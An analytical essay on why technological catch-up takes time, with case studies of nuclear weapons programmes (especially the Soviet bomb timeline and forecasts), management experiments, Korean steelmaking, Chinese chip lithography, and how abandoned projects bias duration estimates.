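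Another possibility is that the later leaders didn't want the weapons enough. Hymans left out countries that only explored the idea, and he points to France, where the project took less than six years even though several prime ministers tried to ignore it. He thinks leaders tend to lose interest because a project is going badly. This is plausible, but weak commitment could also slow a project, and his cases can't separate the two effects.

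Most of the countries that began early projects were industrialized, while most of those that began later ones were not, and this difference is the hardest explanation to rule out. Hymans shows that money alone can't be the reason, since the countries that failed had higher average incomes at the start than those that succeeded. But oil income does not provide experienced machinists, reliable suppliers or a large pool of engineers. Countries with professional civil services usually have more of these too, and 17 cases are too few to separate the effects of these resources from those of the civil service.

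China is an awkward case for Hymans's theory because it succeeded in nine years even though it was poor and Mao often overrode his own officials. Hymans credits the project's head, Nie Rongzhen, who protected his experts and finished three years early. That may be right, but a theory of institutions is weaker if it can explain an exception by one manager's talent.

China's nuclear submarine project was still under way when Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, and its scientists ended up working on pig farms. The country's weapons project escaped because it had reached its goal two years earlier. Political interference could evidently delay a project by years, however good its managers were.

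Reviewers have accepted Hymans's general point about management more readily than his theory. Hibbs (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, agreed that the book's case histories show that good management matters, but noted that Hymans was trying to prove something far more ambitious. Hibbs also took the Chinese case to suggest that a project needs high priority as well as good managers and freedom from interference.

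Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Unclear Physics*, studied Iraq and Libya using new documents and interviews. She also blames weak states, but thinks Iraq came close to succeeding while Libya did not. She doubts that the two rulers controlled their scientists as much as outsiders assumed. If she is right, some of the lost time came from too little supervision rather than too much. Both problems belong to the institutional part of the delay, but a remedy for one could make the other worse.

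### Better management with the same machines

An experiment can avoid many of these difficulties by changing how some factories are run while leaving their equipment alone. Nicholas Bloom, Benn Eifert, Aprajit Mahajan and colleagues (2013) did this with large textile firms near Mumbai, and reported the results in *Does Management Matter?*

The researchers chose at random which plants would get full help from an international consulting firm. Consultants spent a month studying each of the 20 plants, then stayed four more months in 14 of them to introduce better practices. Most of the 38 practices were simple, such as recording defects every day, maintaining looms before they broke down and keeping track of the yarn in the storeroom.

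In the first year, productivity rose by 17 percent in the plants that got full help, compared with the others. The plants with full help also made fewer faulty goods and kept less stock, and within three years their owners had opened more plants. Because the help was assigned at random, better machines or richer owners are unlikely to explain the difference, although 20 plants is a small sample.

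If all of that gain went into output, a plant would make in a little over ten months what it used to make in a year. The effect is real but much smaller than the ten-year gap between Hymans's early and late projects. The textile firms already had working factories and customers, and nobody was threatening their engineers. A new project with many dependent steps could lose more time, because one bad decision can delay every step that follows.

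The owners had gone without these practices for years, mainly because they had not heard of them or did not believe they would be profitable. Some institutional delay therefore comes from a lack of knowledge, and four months of advice removed part of it. Better advice would have helped POSCO less in 1968, when its managers already knew they needed a loan. Many of the oil and gas projects in the earlier study of construction costs could have been both faster and cheaper, and they probably had room for the same kind of improvement as the textile plants.

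### Speed by compulsion

A strong state can also shorten a delay by ordering people and materials to where it wants them. South Korea did this in ordinary industry, and Stalin did it on a far larger scale for the Soviet bomb.

Park Chung-hee put soldiers to work on the highway between Seoul and Busan, which opened in 1970. Horikane reports that it cost about an eighth as much as Japanese highways of the time and took far less time to build. Some of the saving came from building to a lower standard, with asphalt instead of concrete and traffic lights instead of bridges at some junctions. A memorial beside the road commemorates 77 people who died building it.

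The first stage of the Pohang steelworks fell three months behind schedule. Park Tae-joon told his staff that if they failed they should all jump into the sea. Lee and Lee write that POSCO made up the delay by working around the clock and finished a month early.

The mill also needed about 7.6 square kilometres of land where people were living and farming. The authorities offered these residents less than the market price. Chang describes how they marched, held sit-ins and hung white flags on their houses, and how some chased officials away with sickles. Talks over the price lasted more than six months.

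The government then sent in teams of local officials, some to pull down the houses and others to guard against violence and keep residents from gathering. The police and the intelligence service put pressure on individual families. In places, contractors pumped dredged sand onto the site while the houses were still standing. Officials had promised the residents jobs at the steelworks, but only about five of them got one, mostly as guards.

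Some of this may not have saved any time, although a calendar of the project records all of it as time saved, if it records it at all. Work on the site and harbour began in 1968, when the government still expected KISA's loans that year, but the money for the mill did not come until December 1969.

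## The Soviet atomic bomb as a complete timeline

In September 1945, General Leslie Groves gave the American War Department his estimate of how long the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb. Groves had run the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the war. He allowed three years for the science and five for the industrial problems if the Soviet Union made a major effort, or seven to ten years at a peacetime pace. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Experts rarely divide a catch-up delay into parts in advance, and Groves's division can be checked against Soviet records.

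### The forecasts

Gordin quotes Groves's figures from the notes of a meeting, and they are ambiguous. The bomb would have been due in 1953 if the science had to come first, since three years plus five is eight, or in 1950 if scientists and builders worked at the same time. Groves probably expected considerable overlap, since eight years would have been no faster than his own peacetime estimate.

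His later figures were higher. In October he told Congress that a powerful country would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how "all-out" its effort was. In November he said that a completely secret project would take 15 to 20 years. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, the industrialists who had built the American plants supported the view that the United States was three to ten years ahead in production facilities. Many physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and had a higher opinion of them. They tended to expect a bomb in about five years.

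The table compares some of the forecasts with the actual date. The American and British intelligence estimates come from *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). The Soviet target comes from an order that Stalin signed, *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (Wilson Center, 1946).

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of the bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, assuming a major effort | September 1945 | 1950 or 1953 | 1 or 4 years too late |
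| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | 2 years too late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | Late 1947 | 20 months too early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| Soviet government (target) | June 1946 | January 1948 | 20 months too early |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | Up to 4 years too late |
| British intelligence | July 1948 | January 1951 | 16 months too late |
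| CIA | August 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years too late |

The Soviet planners knew far more about their own project than any American did, but their forecast was off by about as much as those of the better American forecasters. This may be partly because governments set early deadlines to make people hurry. But the historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, thinks the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, was simply too optimistic. He said in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Kurchatov first promised a bomb in 1947, and that Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, later had to tell Stalin they would miss the date.

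### From a small laboratory to a test

Soviet physicists were studying nuclear chain reactions before the war, but most turned to other work when Germany invaded in June 1941. That autumn, a Soviet agent in London passed on a secret British report which concluded that a bomb was feasible within a few years. Holloway says Moscow did nothing with the report at first. The German army was approaching the city, and Beria suspected a trap.

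Stalin ordered a return to uranium research on 28 September 1942. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) lists what Kurchatov had at the start, including 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and ten apartments. In July 1943 he wanted the country to accumulate 100 tons of uranium over the next two years. By early 1944 his laboratory of about 100 people had finished its theoretical work and needed uranium to go further. That April the government ordered half a ton of uranium metal for the year, although the first reactor would need nearly 50 tons.

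The lack of uranium was a physical obstacle with an institutional cause. The Soviet Union had hardly looked for uranium, because it was fighting for survival and few of its leaders thought a bomb could affect the war.

After the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet government changed its priorities and accepted the risk of waste to save time. On 20 August 1945 Stalin put a special committee under Beria in charge of the whole project. *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov* (1946) records that in January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov and Soviet leaders not to look for cheap ways of doing the work. The June 1946 order let builders start on the weapons laboratory without approved plans or cost estimates, and the government paid whatever they actually spent. Kurchatov also chose the type of reactor that would produce plutonium for the bomb more than a year before his small experimental reactor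 showed that the principle worked.

The experimental reactor started on 25 December 1946. The production reactor reached its design capacity in June 1948. The plant that extracted the plutonium opened in December 1948, and a plant that made the plutonium into metal parts followed in February 1949. By the middle of 1949, the Soviets had made enough plutonium for one bomb.

The last column of this table shows what was probably on the critical path in each period. It is inferred from the dates because no complete schedule with each task's float is available.

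| Period | Months | Main work | What held up the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1942 to August 1945 | 35 | Research in a small laboratory | Low priority, which left the laboratory without uranium |
| August 1945 to December 1946 | 16 | Finding uranium and building the experimental reactor | Uranium supply |
| December 1946 to June 1948 | 18 | Building the production reactor | Construction and uranium supply |
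| June 1948 to mid-1949 | 12 | Making plutonium | The ramp at the new plants |
| Mid-1949 to August 1949 | 2 | Making the parts and preparing the test | Final manufacture |

Designing the bomb took much of the physicists' time, but it was probably not on the critical path. The government wanted a test by January 1948, when the production reactor was still almost six months from full operation. Even with a perfect design, the test would have had to wait for plutonium until the middle of 1949. It took place about two months later, so the design can't have delayed it by much.

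The production reactor had trouble starting up. Holloway recalled in the interview that the Soviets had to close their first reactor for a year. A stoppage that long can't fit between June 1948 and mid-1949 if the same reactor also made the plutonium, so it was presumably shorter, though every month would still have delayed the test.

The United States started its first reactor on 2 December 1942 and tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, a little over 31 months later. The Soviet Union took 32 months to go from its first reactor to its first test, and was four years behind the United States at both steps.

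CIA analysts came close to using this comparison correctly. In June 1947 they guessed that the Soviet Union had, at best, just got a small experimental reactor working. Assuming it would then move at the American pace, they gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a bomb. Had they known that the reactor started in December 1946, the same calculation would have given August 1949.

Steury thinks that American experience was not a valid timetable for the Soviet project. That seems too harsh, since the American timetable would have predicted the date of the Soviet bomb well if it had been given the right starting date. The close match must be partly luck, though, because the Soviet Union had stolen plans, which should have made it faster, and a ruined economy, which should have made it slower.

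### Where the uranium came from

Groves had a secret reason for expecting a long delay. According to Gordin, an organization Groves ran controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment that could help a country produce uranium.

In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium. Steury writes that the best American ore was at least half uranium, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore with only 1 or 2 percent. Even with no waste, one ton of uranium required two tons of the rich ore or 50 to 100 tons of the poor ore.

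Two uranium finds in Germany helped the Soviet project. In 1945 Yulii Khariton, who later led the design of the bomb, found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov told him that this saved a year in building the experimental reactor. It may have saved less time on the bomb as a whole, since the production reactor also needed uranium, which had to come from new mines. In 1946 prospectors discovered large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in Soviet-occupied Germany. Most of the early project's uranium came from Eastern Europe.

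The project needed far more people for mining and building than for physics. Holloway cites official figures showing that more than 600,000 people were involved in 1951. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, over 100,000 were mining or looking for it in the Soviet Union, and more than 200,000 worked in construction. The weapons laboratory and the nuclear plants together had about 100,000. In May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria had asked for only 400 more people for the main laboratory. The 1951 figures are from two years after the test and measure effort rather than delay, but they are consistent with the dates in the timeline.

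Groves and the CIA were right that uranium would slow the Soviet Union down, but they mistook the known deposits for all there was. Before the war, hardly anyone had a reason to look for uranium. Once governments started searching, they found it was fairly plentiful.

The CIA kept its estimate despite good evidence against it. Steury describes reports that a German chemical plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of a material with no plausible use on that scale except making uranium metal. The analysts calculated that this could make up to 60 tons of uranium a month, but they concluded that the Soviet Union lacked the ore for a programme that large.

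### How much time espionage saved

Most estimates of the time that espionage saved are a year or two. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory, put it at about a year but don't explain how they got that figure. An unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare puts it at one to two years. Holloway, who has studied the records more closely than most, gave no number in his interview but said that Soviet physicists could have gone ahead more slowly without the intelligence. As late as 1950, the CIA believed that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from espionage.

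Participants had trouble judging how much intelligence helped the project. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, and some thought another secret group was working on the same problems. Arkadii Kruglov's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (2002) reports that a few of Kurchatov's senior deputies also saw the intelligence documents. Kruglov, who worked in the Soviet nuclear industry, quotes Khariton as saying that intelligence saved time and helped the first test succeed.

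The most famous stolen document was a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed to the Soviets in 1945. The first Soviet bomb largely copied the American design. Since the project had no plutonium for a bomb until the middle of 1949, finishing the design sooner would not have brought forward the test in August 1949. The description could have saved a year only if Soviet physicists would have needed until about August 1950 to design a bomb without it.

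The Soviets may well have needed that long, but nobody can verify this. They also did not get the full benefit of Fuchs's description. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the British and American bomb, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1995 that Khariton's team had to check everything because they couldn't be sure it was reliable.

Intelligence about factories may have been more valuable than the bomb's design. By mid-1943 Kurchatov had received 237 documents on how to produce the materials for a bomb. Such information could keep him from building the wrong plant, which would have wasted years of construction. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, Kurchatov chose between two types of production reactor, and the one he picked promised plutonium a year sooner. They credit this choice to Soviet experiments and a study of what Soviet industry could make, so it isn't evidence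 for espionage, but it shows how a few people's judgement could save a year of physical work.

The Soviet Union also learned a good deal without spies. Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, and in 1945 the American government published a report on how it had organized the project. Both would have helped any country that later tried to build a bomb.

### What Groves got wrong

Gordin thinks Groves correctly identified the slow tasks. The uranium shortage, the state of heavy industry and civilian needs held the Soviet project back more than physics did. But Gordin thinks Groves wrongly judged the Soviet economy by what it could do in normal circumstances. Stalin could take people and materials from a hungry population without facing unrest, and he could strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe. Gordin adds that the physicists' estimates were more accurate because physics was the only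 part of the work that terror could not speed up.

Prisoners did much of the work, including mining uranium in Central Asia and constructing the building for the production reactor. Peierls quotes Holloway's finding that very few of the miners went free, even after serving their sentences. Publishers Weekly's review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* reports his view that the Soviet Union could not have created its atomic industry without slave labour. Holloway (2004), in a review of Kruglov's book, also notes that the hurry damaged workers' health and the environment.

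Gordin's explanation is persuasive but slightly unfair to Groves. Groves's October forecast explicitly depended on how much effort the Soviet Union made, so he had considered the possibility of an extreme effort and underestimated it. In September he had allowed five years for the Soviet Union to solve the industrial problems with a major effort, and it took four. If he meant the five years to include the scientific work, this first forecast was only a year too long and better than most of the physicists' forecasts, and his real failure was to replace it with worse ones.

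Coercion is also hard to separate from priority. The Manhattan Project took about as long without depending on prison labour, but it had a rich economy and plenty of good ore. The Soviet Union probably needed coercion to reach a similar speed with far fewer resources. Even so, it missed the January 1948 deadline in Stalin's June 1946 order by 20 months. Some of that delay went to building and starting up plants that the government already treated as its most urgent task.

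### How much of the delay was thinking

After August 1945, little of the thinking seems to have delayed the bomb. Between August and November 1946, Kurchatov's team built, measured and took apart four trial versions of the experimental reactor before the fifth one worked. Later, engineers had to diagnose faults in the production reactor. If all four months of trials and half of the year spent making plutonium went to working things out, instant understanding would have saved ten of the 48 months, or about a fifth. The true saving could be smaller, because the team was also waiting for uranium during the trials.

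The share would be only slightly larger if we counted from 1942, because the physicists did their theoretical work during the war, when the project would have been waiting for uranium and political support anyway. POSCO's learning likewise took place while it was searching for money. The wartime work also makes Groves's forecast of three years for the science hard to check, because Soviet scientists had already been at work for almost three years when he made it.

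The Soviet Union was also trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. This work had the same priority, intelligence documents and help from German specialists as the plutonium work, but according to Holloway it produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kruglov describes serious start-up problems at the enrichment plant. These problems did not delay the first test, because plutonium was ready sooner. If enrichment had been the only route, the test would have come about two years later, and getting a difficult plant to work would have taken a much larger share of the total time.

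The Soviet Union also began with expert physicists, though people disagree about how good they were. Time reported that a team from RAND, an American research organization, judged Soviet nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940 to be as advanced as any country's. Peierls thought it was "not very strong" and wrote that Soviet physicists were frustrated by how quickly the West made discoveries. They could still understand the stolen documents and tell whether they made sense. A country without such physicists might have had uranium and finished plants before its scientists were ready, and the Soviet dates don't show how long that delay would be. The later nuclear projects that Hymans studied, most of them in less industrialized countries, often took much longer or failed.

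## Chinese chip lithography as a catch-up still under way

The Soviet project reached its goal once a single bomb worked. China is trying to build the machines that print advanced chips, and those machines will be useful only if they produce good chips consistently and at an acceptable cost. Nobody knows how long that will take, so the effort is a censored case, meaning that its full delay can't yet be measured.

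A lithography machine shines light from a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, use 193-nanometre light and sharpen the image with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. To print still finer lines, a chipmaker can expose the same layer several times, a method called multipatterning. It works down to the 7-nanometre generation, but below that the cost and the number of spoiled chips become hard to sustain, according to TrendForce (2025). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells, use 13.5-nanometre light and need far fewer exposures.

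### From 2002 to the Shenzhen prototype

In 2002 the Chinese government assigned a new company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), to build a DUV machine. SMEE fell well short, and the government had to renew the effort in 2008, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. In the early 2010s SMEE sold about $50 million worth of a simpler DUV machine, then dropped it for lack of interest. In 2011 it had a prototype machine for making 90-nanometre chips, but it has sold hardly any of these machines. In 2023 a claim that SMEE had built a 28-nanometre machine appeared online and was quickly removed.

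For most of this time, Chinese chipmakers could buy better machines from ASML. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales to China, and ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer there. The United States imposed much broader controls in 2022, and the Dutch government later restricted some immersion machines too. China still imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024.

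Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), published in December, gave the first detailed account of a Chinese EUV machine. A laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The account relies on two anonymous sources, who said that former ASML engineers had built the prototype by reverse-engineering the company's machines, and that this would have been nearly impossible without those engineers.

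The evidence of what China can do with imported DUV machines is firmer. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes TechInsights' teardown of a new Huawei phone chip. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made the chip without EUV, using an improved version of its 7-nanometre process.

In July 2026 Potkin's Reuters report, *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, cited one anonymous source in naming a state-owned company, Aishengna, as the maker of China's first production immersion machines. The Information had reported a day earlier that an unnamed Shanghai company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Corporate records show that Aishengna exists and shares an address with Yuliangsheng, a start-up whose prototype SMIC had been testing since 2025, but they don't show that Aishengna has made anything.

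In October, Huawei's Richard Yu said that China still depends on DUV machines while domestic teams work on EUV (ChinaTechNews, *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture*, 2026). That month, the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source and claimed that 90 percent of its parts were Chinese, but mass production is still three to five years away (Li, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, 2026).

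It is therefore well established that China has an EUV programme, but the condition of the Shenzhen machine remains uncertain. Claims of progress call for some caution because Chinese media reported in March 2025 that Huawei would start trial production with EUV that year, and no primary source ever confirmed it. Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean EUV specialist, suggested in Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that China may publicize prototypes partly to persuade other governments that export restrictions are pointless.

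### Where the time is going

Chinese engineers seem to have spent little of the recent delay working out the basic principle of an EUV machine. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before it settled on tin, and Chinese engineers could start with tin. Understanding each component takes longer. Reuters' sources described a team of about 100 recent graduates who disassemble and reassemble parts from lithography machines. The time they spend on this is cognitive, much like the time the pump maker spent studying a sample.

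The light source is well short of the power a factory needs. In ASML's design, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. A weaker source slows printing because each exposure takes longer. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, while a group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts with a different method, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

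Langdao lists a 1,000-watt laser, more than 15 watts of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous running, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). At that ratio, producing 600 watts of EUV light would take a 40-kilowatt laser. Designing a stronger source is mostly cognitive work, but proving it reliable takes physical time, because a 1,000-hour test lasts six weeks regardless of the engineers' skill.

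Precision optics seem to be the biggest obstacle. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine must guide it with mirrors in a vacuum. The German company Zeiss, which makes these mirrors for ASML, needs months to produce one. Reuters' sources said the Shenzhen machine lags largely because researchers have struggled to obtain such optics. The delay is institutional because of the embargo, but also cognitive because no Chinese institute can yet make equally good mirrors. A supply of Zeiss mirrors would end the delay, as would Zeiss's know-how once China had built a workshop and polished the mirrors.

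ASML also relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. China has been filling the gaps with parts from old ASML machines and from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. Even China's simpler immersion machines depend on imports, and Tom's Hardware blames delayed Japanese components for limiting output to about five machines in 2026. According to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the leading Chinese machine uses Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Building a supplier base takes both knowledge and factories, and one missing part can delay everything else.

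Integration and testing have suffered from poor organization. Chinese suppliers worked separately for years, and no one had the money and influence to make a chip plant try their machines. Huawei now does this job, but it may create a new problem. Reuters' sources said Huawei keeps its teams apart for secrecy, and they don't know what the others are doing. When a pattern is blurred, an engineer needs to know whether the mirror, the light source or the wafer stage is at fault, which is hard to find out if the teams aren't allowed to talk to each other.

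### Yields without EUV

SMIC prints its advanced chips on ASML's immersion machines, so its yields are evidence of how well it uses good older equipment, not of how well Chinese-made machines perform.

The best available figure for SMIC's yield is about 30 percent, which Morgan Stanley expected it to reach on Huawei's AI chips by the end of 2025. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* relayed this forecast from a snippet of the bank's report on social media. A Korean press report reposted on SemiWiki also predicted about 30 percent for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, at a price 50 percent above TSMC's. An online tipster claimed 60 to 70 percent for that process, but Wccftech cited another who said the first had made it up.

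Some of the disagreement could come from chip size. The AI chip in Morgan Stanley's estimate is about 6.65 square centimetres. Under the simple yield formula, a 30 percent yield at that size implies 0.18 fatal defects per square centimetre. A chip of one square centimetre made in the same plant would have a yield of 84 percent. Huawei cut the area to about four square centimetres for its 2026 model, which would raise the yield to 49 percent. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason for the change.

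Multipatterning lowers yields even when the engineers do everything well. If a chip needs 40 extra exposures and each one spoils 1 percent of the chips, the plant loses about a third of its output. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, lists larger chips and longer manufacturing times among the other drawbacks.

But SMIC's trouble can't all be due to its machines. TSMC began commercial 7-nanometre production in 2018 with immersion machines and multipatterning, so a plant with enough experience can make that generation of chips profitably this way. SMIC's newest process is harder than TSMC's first 7-nanometre process. *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026) reports that SMIC's process has about the same transistor density as N6, a later TSMC process, but makes slower and less efficient chips.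 SMIC also has worse access to other equipment, but a good part of the gap still seems to come from know-how.

### What the export controls have done

Reuters' sources said the controls had slowed China for years and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total computing power will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

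Epoch AI attributes this year's low output mainly to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor, rather than to lithography. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before American controls on this memory took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. A working EUV machine would therefore not have solved Huawei's most urgent problem, although Epoch AI expects the weakness of each chip to matter more by 2028.

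The controls have also helped Chinese toolmakers find customers. A chip plant that could buy from ASML had no reason to risk its wafers on a machine from SMEE. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate such a machine". Chinese plants bought about 10 percent of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2022 and 35 percent in 2025. The domestic share of lithography equipment was still only 18 percent, mostly machines for less demanding work. Since the end of 2025, the government has required chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half of the equipment for it from domestic suppliers.

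The controls lengthened the wait for parts but shortened the wait for a first customer, which had held SMEE back for most of its existence. It is hard to say which effect will be larger. A stricter American bill, the MATCH Act, would also stop foreign firms from servicing the immersion machines SMIC already has. That could reduce China's output of advanced chips long before its own machines are ready.

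### Target dates and ASML's record

The Chinese government wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, according to Reuters' sources, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Those dates are three and five years after the prototype was built. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001 and says the first commercial chips came 18 years later, in 2019.

These intervals end at different points. The Chinese targets are for working chips, perhaps only a few, while ASML's 18 years ended with chips on sale. ASML shipped demonstration machines to research centres from 2006 and needed another 13 years to reach commercial production. China could meet its 2028 target and still be a decade away from printing chips in quantity.

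AI Futures Project estimates a date for volume production by matching the Chinese prototype to an early ASML machine and assuming that China will progress at ASML's pace from that point. It uses the 2006 and 2008 machines in the table because the Chinese prototype relies on foreign parts and seems cruder than ASML's first full prototype of 2010. The other two rows show how much the estimated date depends on which machine is chosen.

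| ASML machine at a similar stage | Year | Years to commercial 5-nanometre production in 2020 | Same interval counted from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working prototype | 2001 | 19 | 2044 |
| Early demonstration machine | 2006 | 14 | 2039 |
| Late demonstration machine | 2008 | 12 | 2037 |
| First full prototype | 2010 | 10 | 2035 |

The same method gives a date of 2033 to 2036 for Chinese immersion machines that can make 7-nanometre chips in volume. It would also have given the right date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but that is weak support for the method because it is a single case involving a very different product.

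A follower may be faster than ASML was. It knows which approach worked and can skip those that failed. ASML's suppliers had to be convinced that EUV would be profitable, while a Chinese state fund has about $48 billion to invest in the chip industry and lists lithography as a target. In Mansfield's study, imitators took 70 percent as long as innovators on average. At that rate, the intervals of 12 and 14 years would shrink to about eight and ten, and volume production would come between 2033 and 2035.

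China often can't buy the parts it needs, though, as the firms Mansfield studied usually could. ASML worked with suppliers that already led the world, such as Zeiss, and with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, which invested in it and tested its machines in some of the best chip plants. SMIC has less experience, so its engineers may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused a bad wafer. China has also barely started on the light-sensitive coatings that EUV needs.

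Experts' forecasts differ partly because the experts are predicting different things, and all of them could be right. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030, a label that would have fitted ASML's machines from 2006 to 2019. The Korean specialists Jo interviewed doubted that China could have a viable machine within a decade. The head of Zeiss's semiconductor business called 15 years realistic, according to a second-hand account in HostZealot's *Western Experts*, but admitted that Chinese progress is hard to judge from outside. To reach volume production before about 2033, China would have to move faster than both ASML and an ordinary imitator.

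### Know-how or components

There is a good case that most of the remaining delay comes from a lack of know-how. SMEE struggled for 16 years before the United States began its campaign against EUV sales. SMIC's yields appear low even on ASML machines. The Shenzhen prototype contains many foreign parts, yet the machine had not exposed any wafers, Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, seven industry experts rated skilled people as China's greatest need in chipmaking equipment. They gave this about as much weight as investment, blueprints and access to foreign machines combined. The survey was small, however, and predates the broad controls of 2022.

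The other view is that Chinese engineers mostly know what to do and are waiting for restricted components and test results. The reported trouble with optics and the shortage of Japanese parts both fit this view. Jeff Koch of SemiAnalysis told Reuters that a Chinese EUV machine was "technically feasible" and only a matter of time. Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that a chipmaker needs a machine to stay reliable over thousands of wafer runs, which a newly delivered machine has not had time to complete.

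Immersion machines should show sooner than EUV machines whether components or know-how is the main constraint. If Aishengna delivers only a handful by the end of 2027, but each one works well in SMIC's plant, then the main constraint is components. If it delivers 20 and they print slowly or misalign the layers, the constraint is more likely know-how. For comparison, ASML's best immersion machine prints 330 wafers an hour and aligns layers to within 2.5 nanometres. Steady improvement with every thousand wafers would suggest that slow machines mainly need testing time, but if they stop improving after many runs, the engineers probably can't find the fault.

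For EUV, the most informative event would be a switch from foreign to Chinese mirrors. Suppose the Shenzhen machine prints working chips around 2030 with salvaged foreign optics. If it then fails with Chinese mirrors, and each new set is no better than the last, the problem is knowledge. The problem is production capacity if the Chinese mirrors work but the workshop can finish only a few a year.

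Outsiders may have trouble seeing any of this. Aishengna has published no figures on speed or alignment. A laboratory can take apart a finished chip and measure its lines, but it can't count the chips the factory threw away.

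## What the failures do to the estimates

If China eventually mass-produces good chips with its own EUV machines, historians will be able to record how long it took. If it gives up, the effort will probably drop out of most comparisons because it will have no finishing date. A successful company keeps archives and has reason to give economists access, but after a failure the staff scatter and the ministry that paid has little reason to publish the accounts. FlightGlobal reported that Indonesia's state aircraft maker had never fully opened its books when the government cut off its money in 1998.

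*Interrupted Innovation* (Vértesy, 2011) found that research on newcomers to the aerospace industry concentrates on a few successes, such as the Brazilian plane maker Embraer, but failure is common there. *High technology in developing countries* notes that some companies have tried for decades to establish themselves, and that many in industrialized countries failed too.

### Ten projects, three successes

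Suppose ten countries each decide to build a steelworks. Three succeed, after 5, 6 and 7 years, and the other seven give up after 12 years each. A historian who studies only the working plants finds that a steelworks takes six years on average. A minister who reads the history will expect steel in six years, although seven of the ten countries had none after 12 years.

A simple correction counts everybody's years. The successes took 18 years in all and the abandoned projects 84, which makes 102 project-years and three successes. If a project has the same chance of succeeding in every year, the best estimate of that chance is 3/102, or about 3 percent a year. The average time to success is then

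total project-years / number of successes = 102 / 3 = 34 years.

The 34-year figure is an extrapolation from projects that ran for 12 years at most, and only three of them succeeded. With so few successes, chance alone leaves a 95 percent range of roughly 12 to 165 years.

The chance of success is also unlikely to be the same every year. Nobody finishes a steelworks in the first year, and a plant that has stood half-built for a decade may be further from producing steel than it was at the start. Without assuming a constant chance, the data show only that three projects in ten finished within 12 years. If the other seven could never have worked, for lack of ore or customers, they have no average time to success.

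The correction also assumes that the abandoned projects had the same prospects as those that continued. If the seven countries had given up after three years instead of 12, the total would be 39 project-years and the corrected average would be 13 years. That average might be reasonable if unrelated coups had ended the projects, but it is much too low if the countries stopped because their engineers saw no progress.

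A more flexible method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, does not assume a constant chance of success but estimates the chance for each year from the projects still running. Only three projects are still running in the fifth year, and all three succeed by the seventh, so the method does even worse here, implying that all ten would have finished within seven years.

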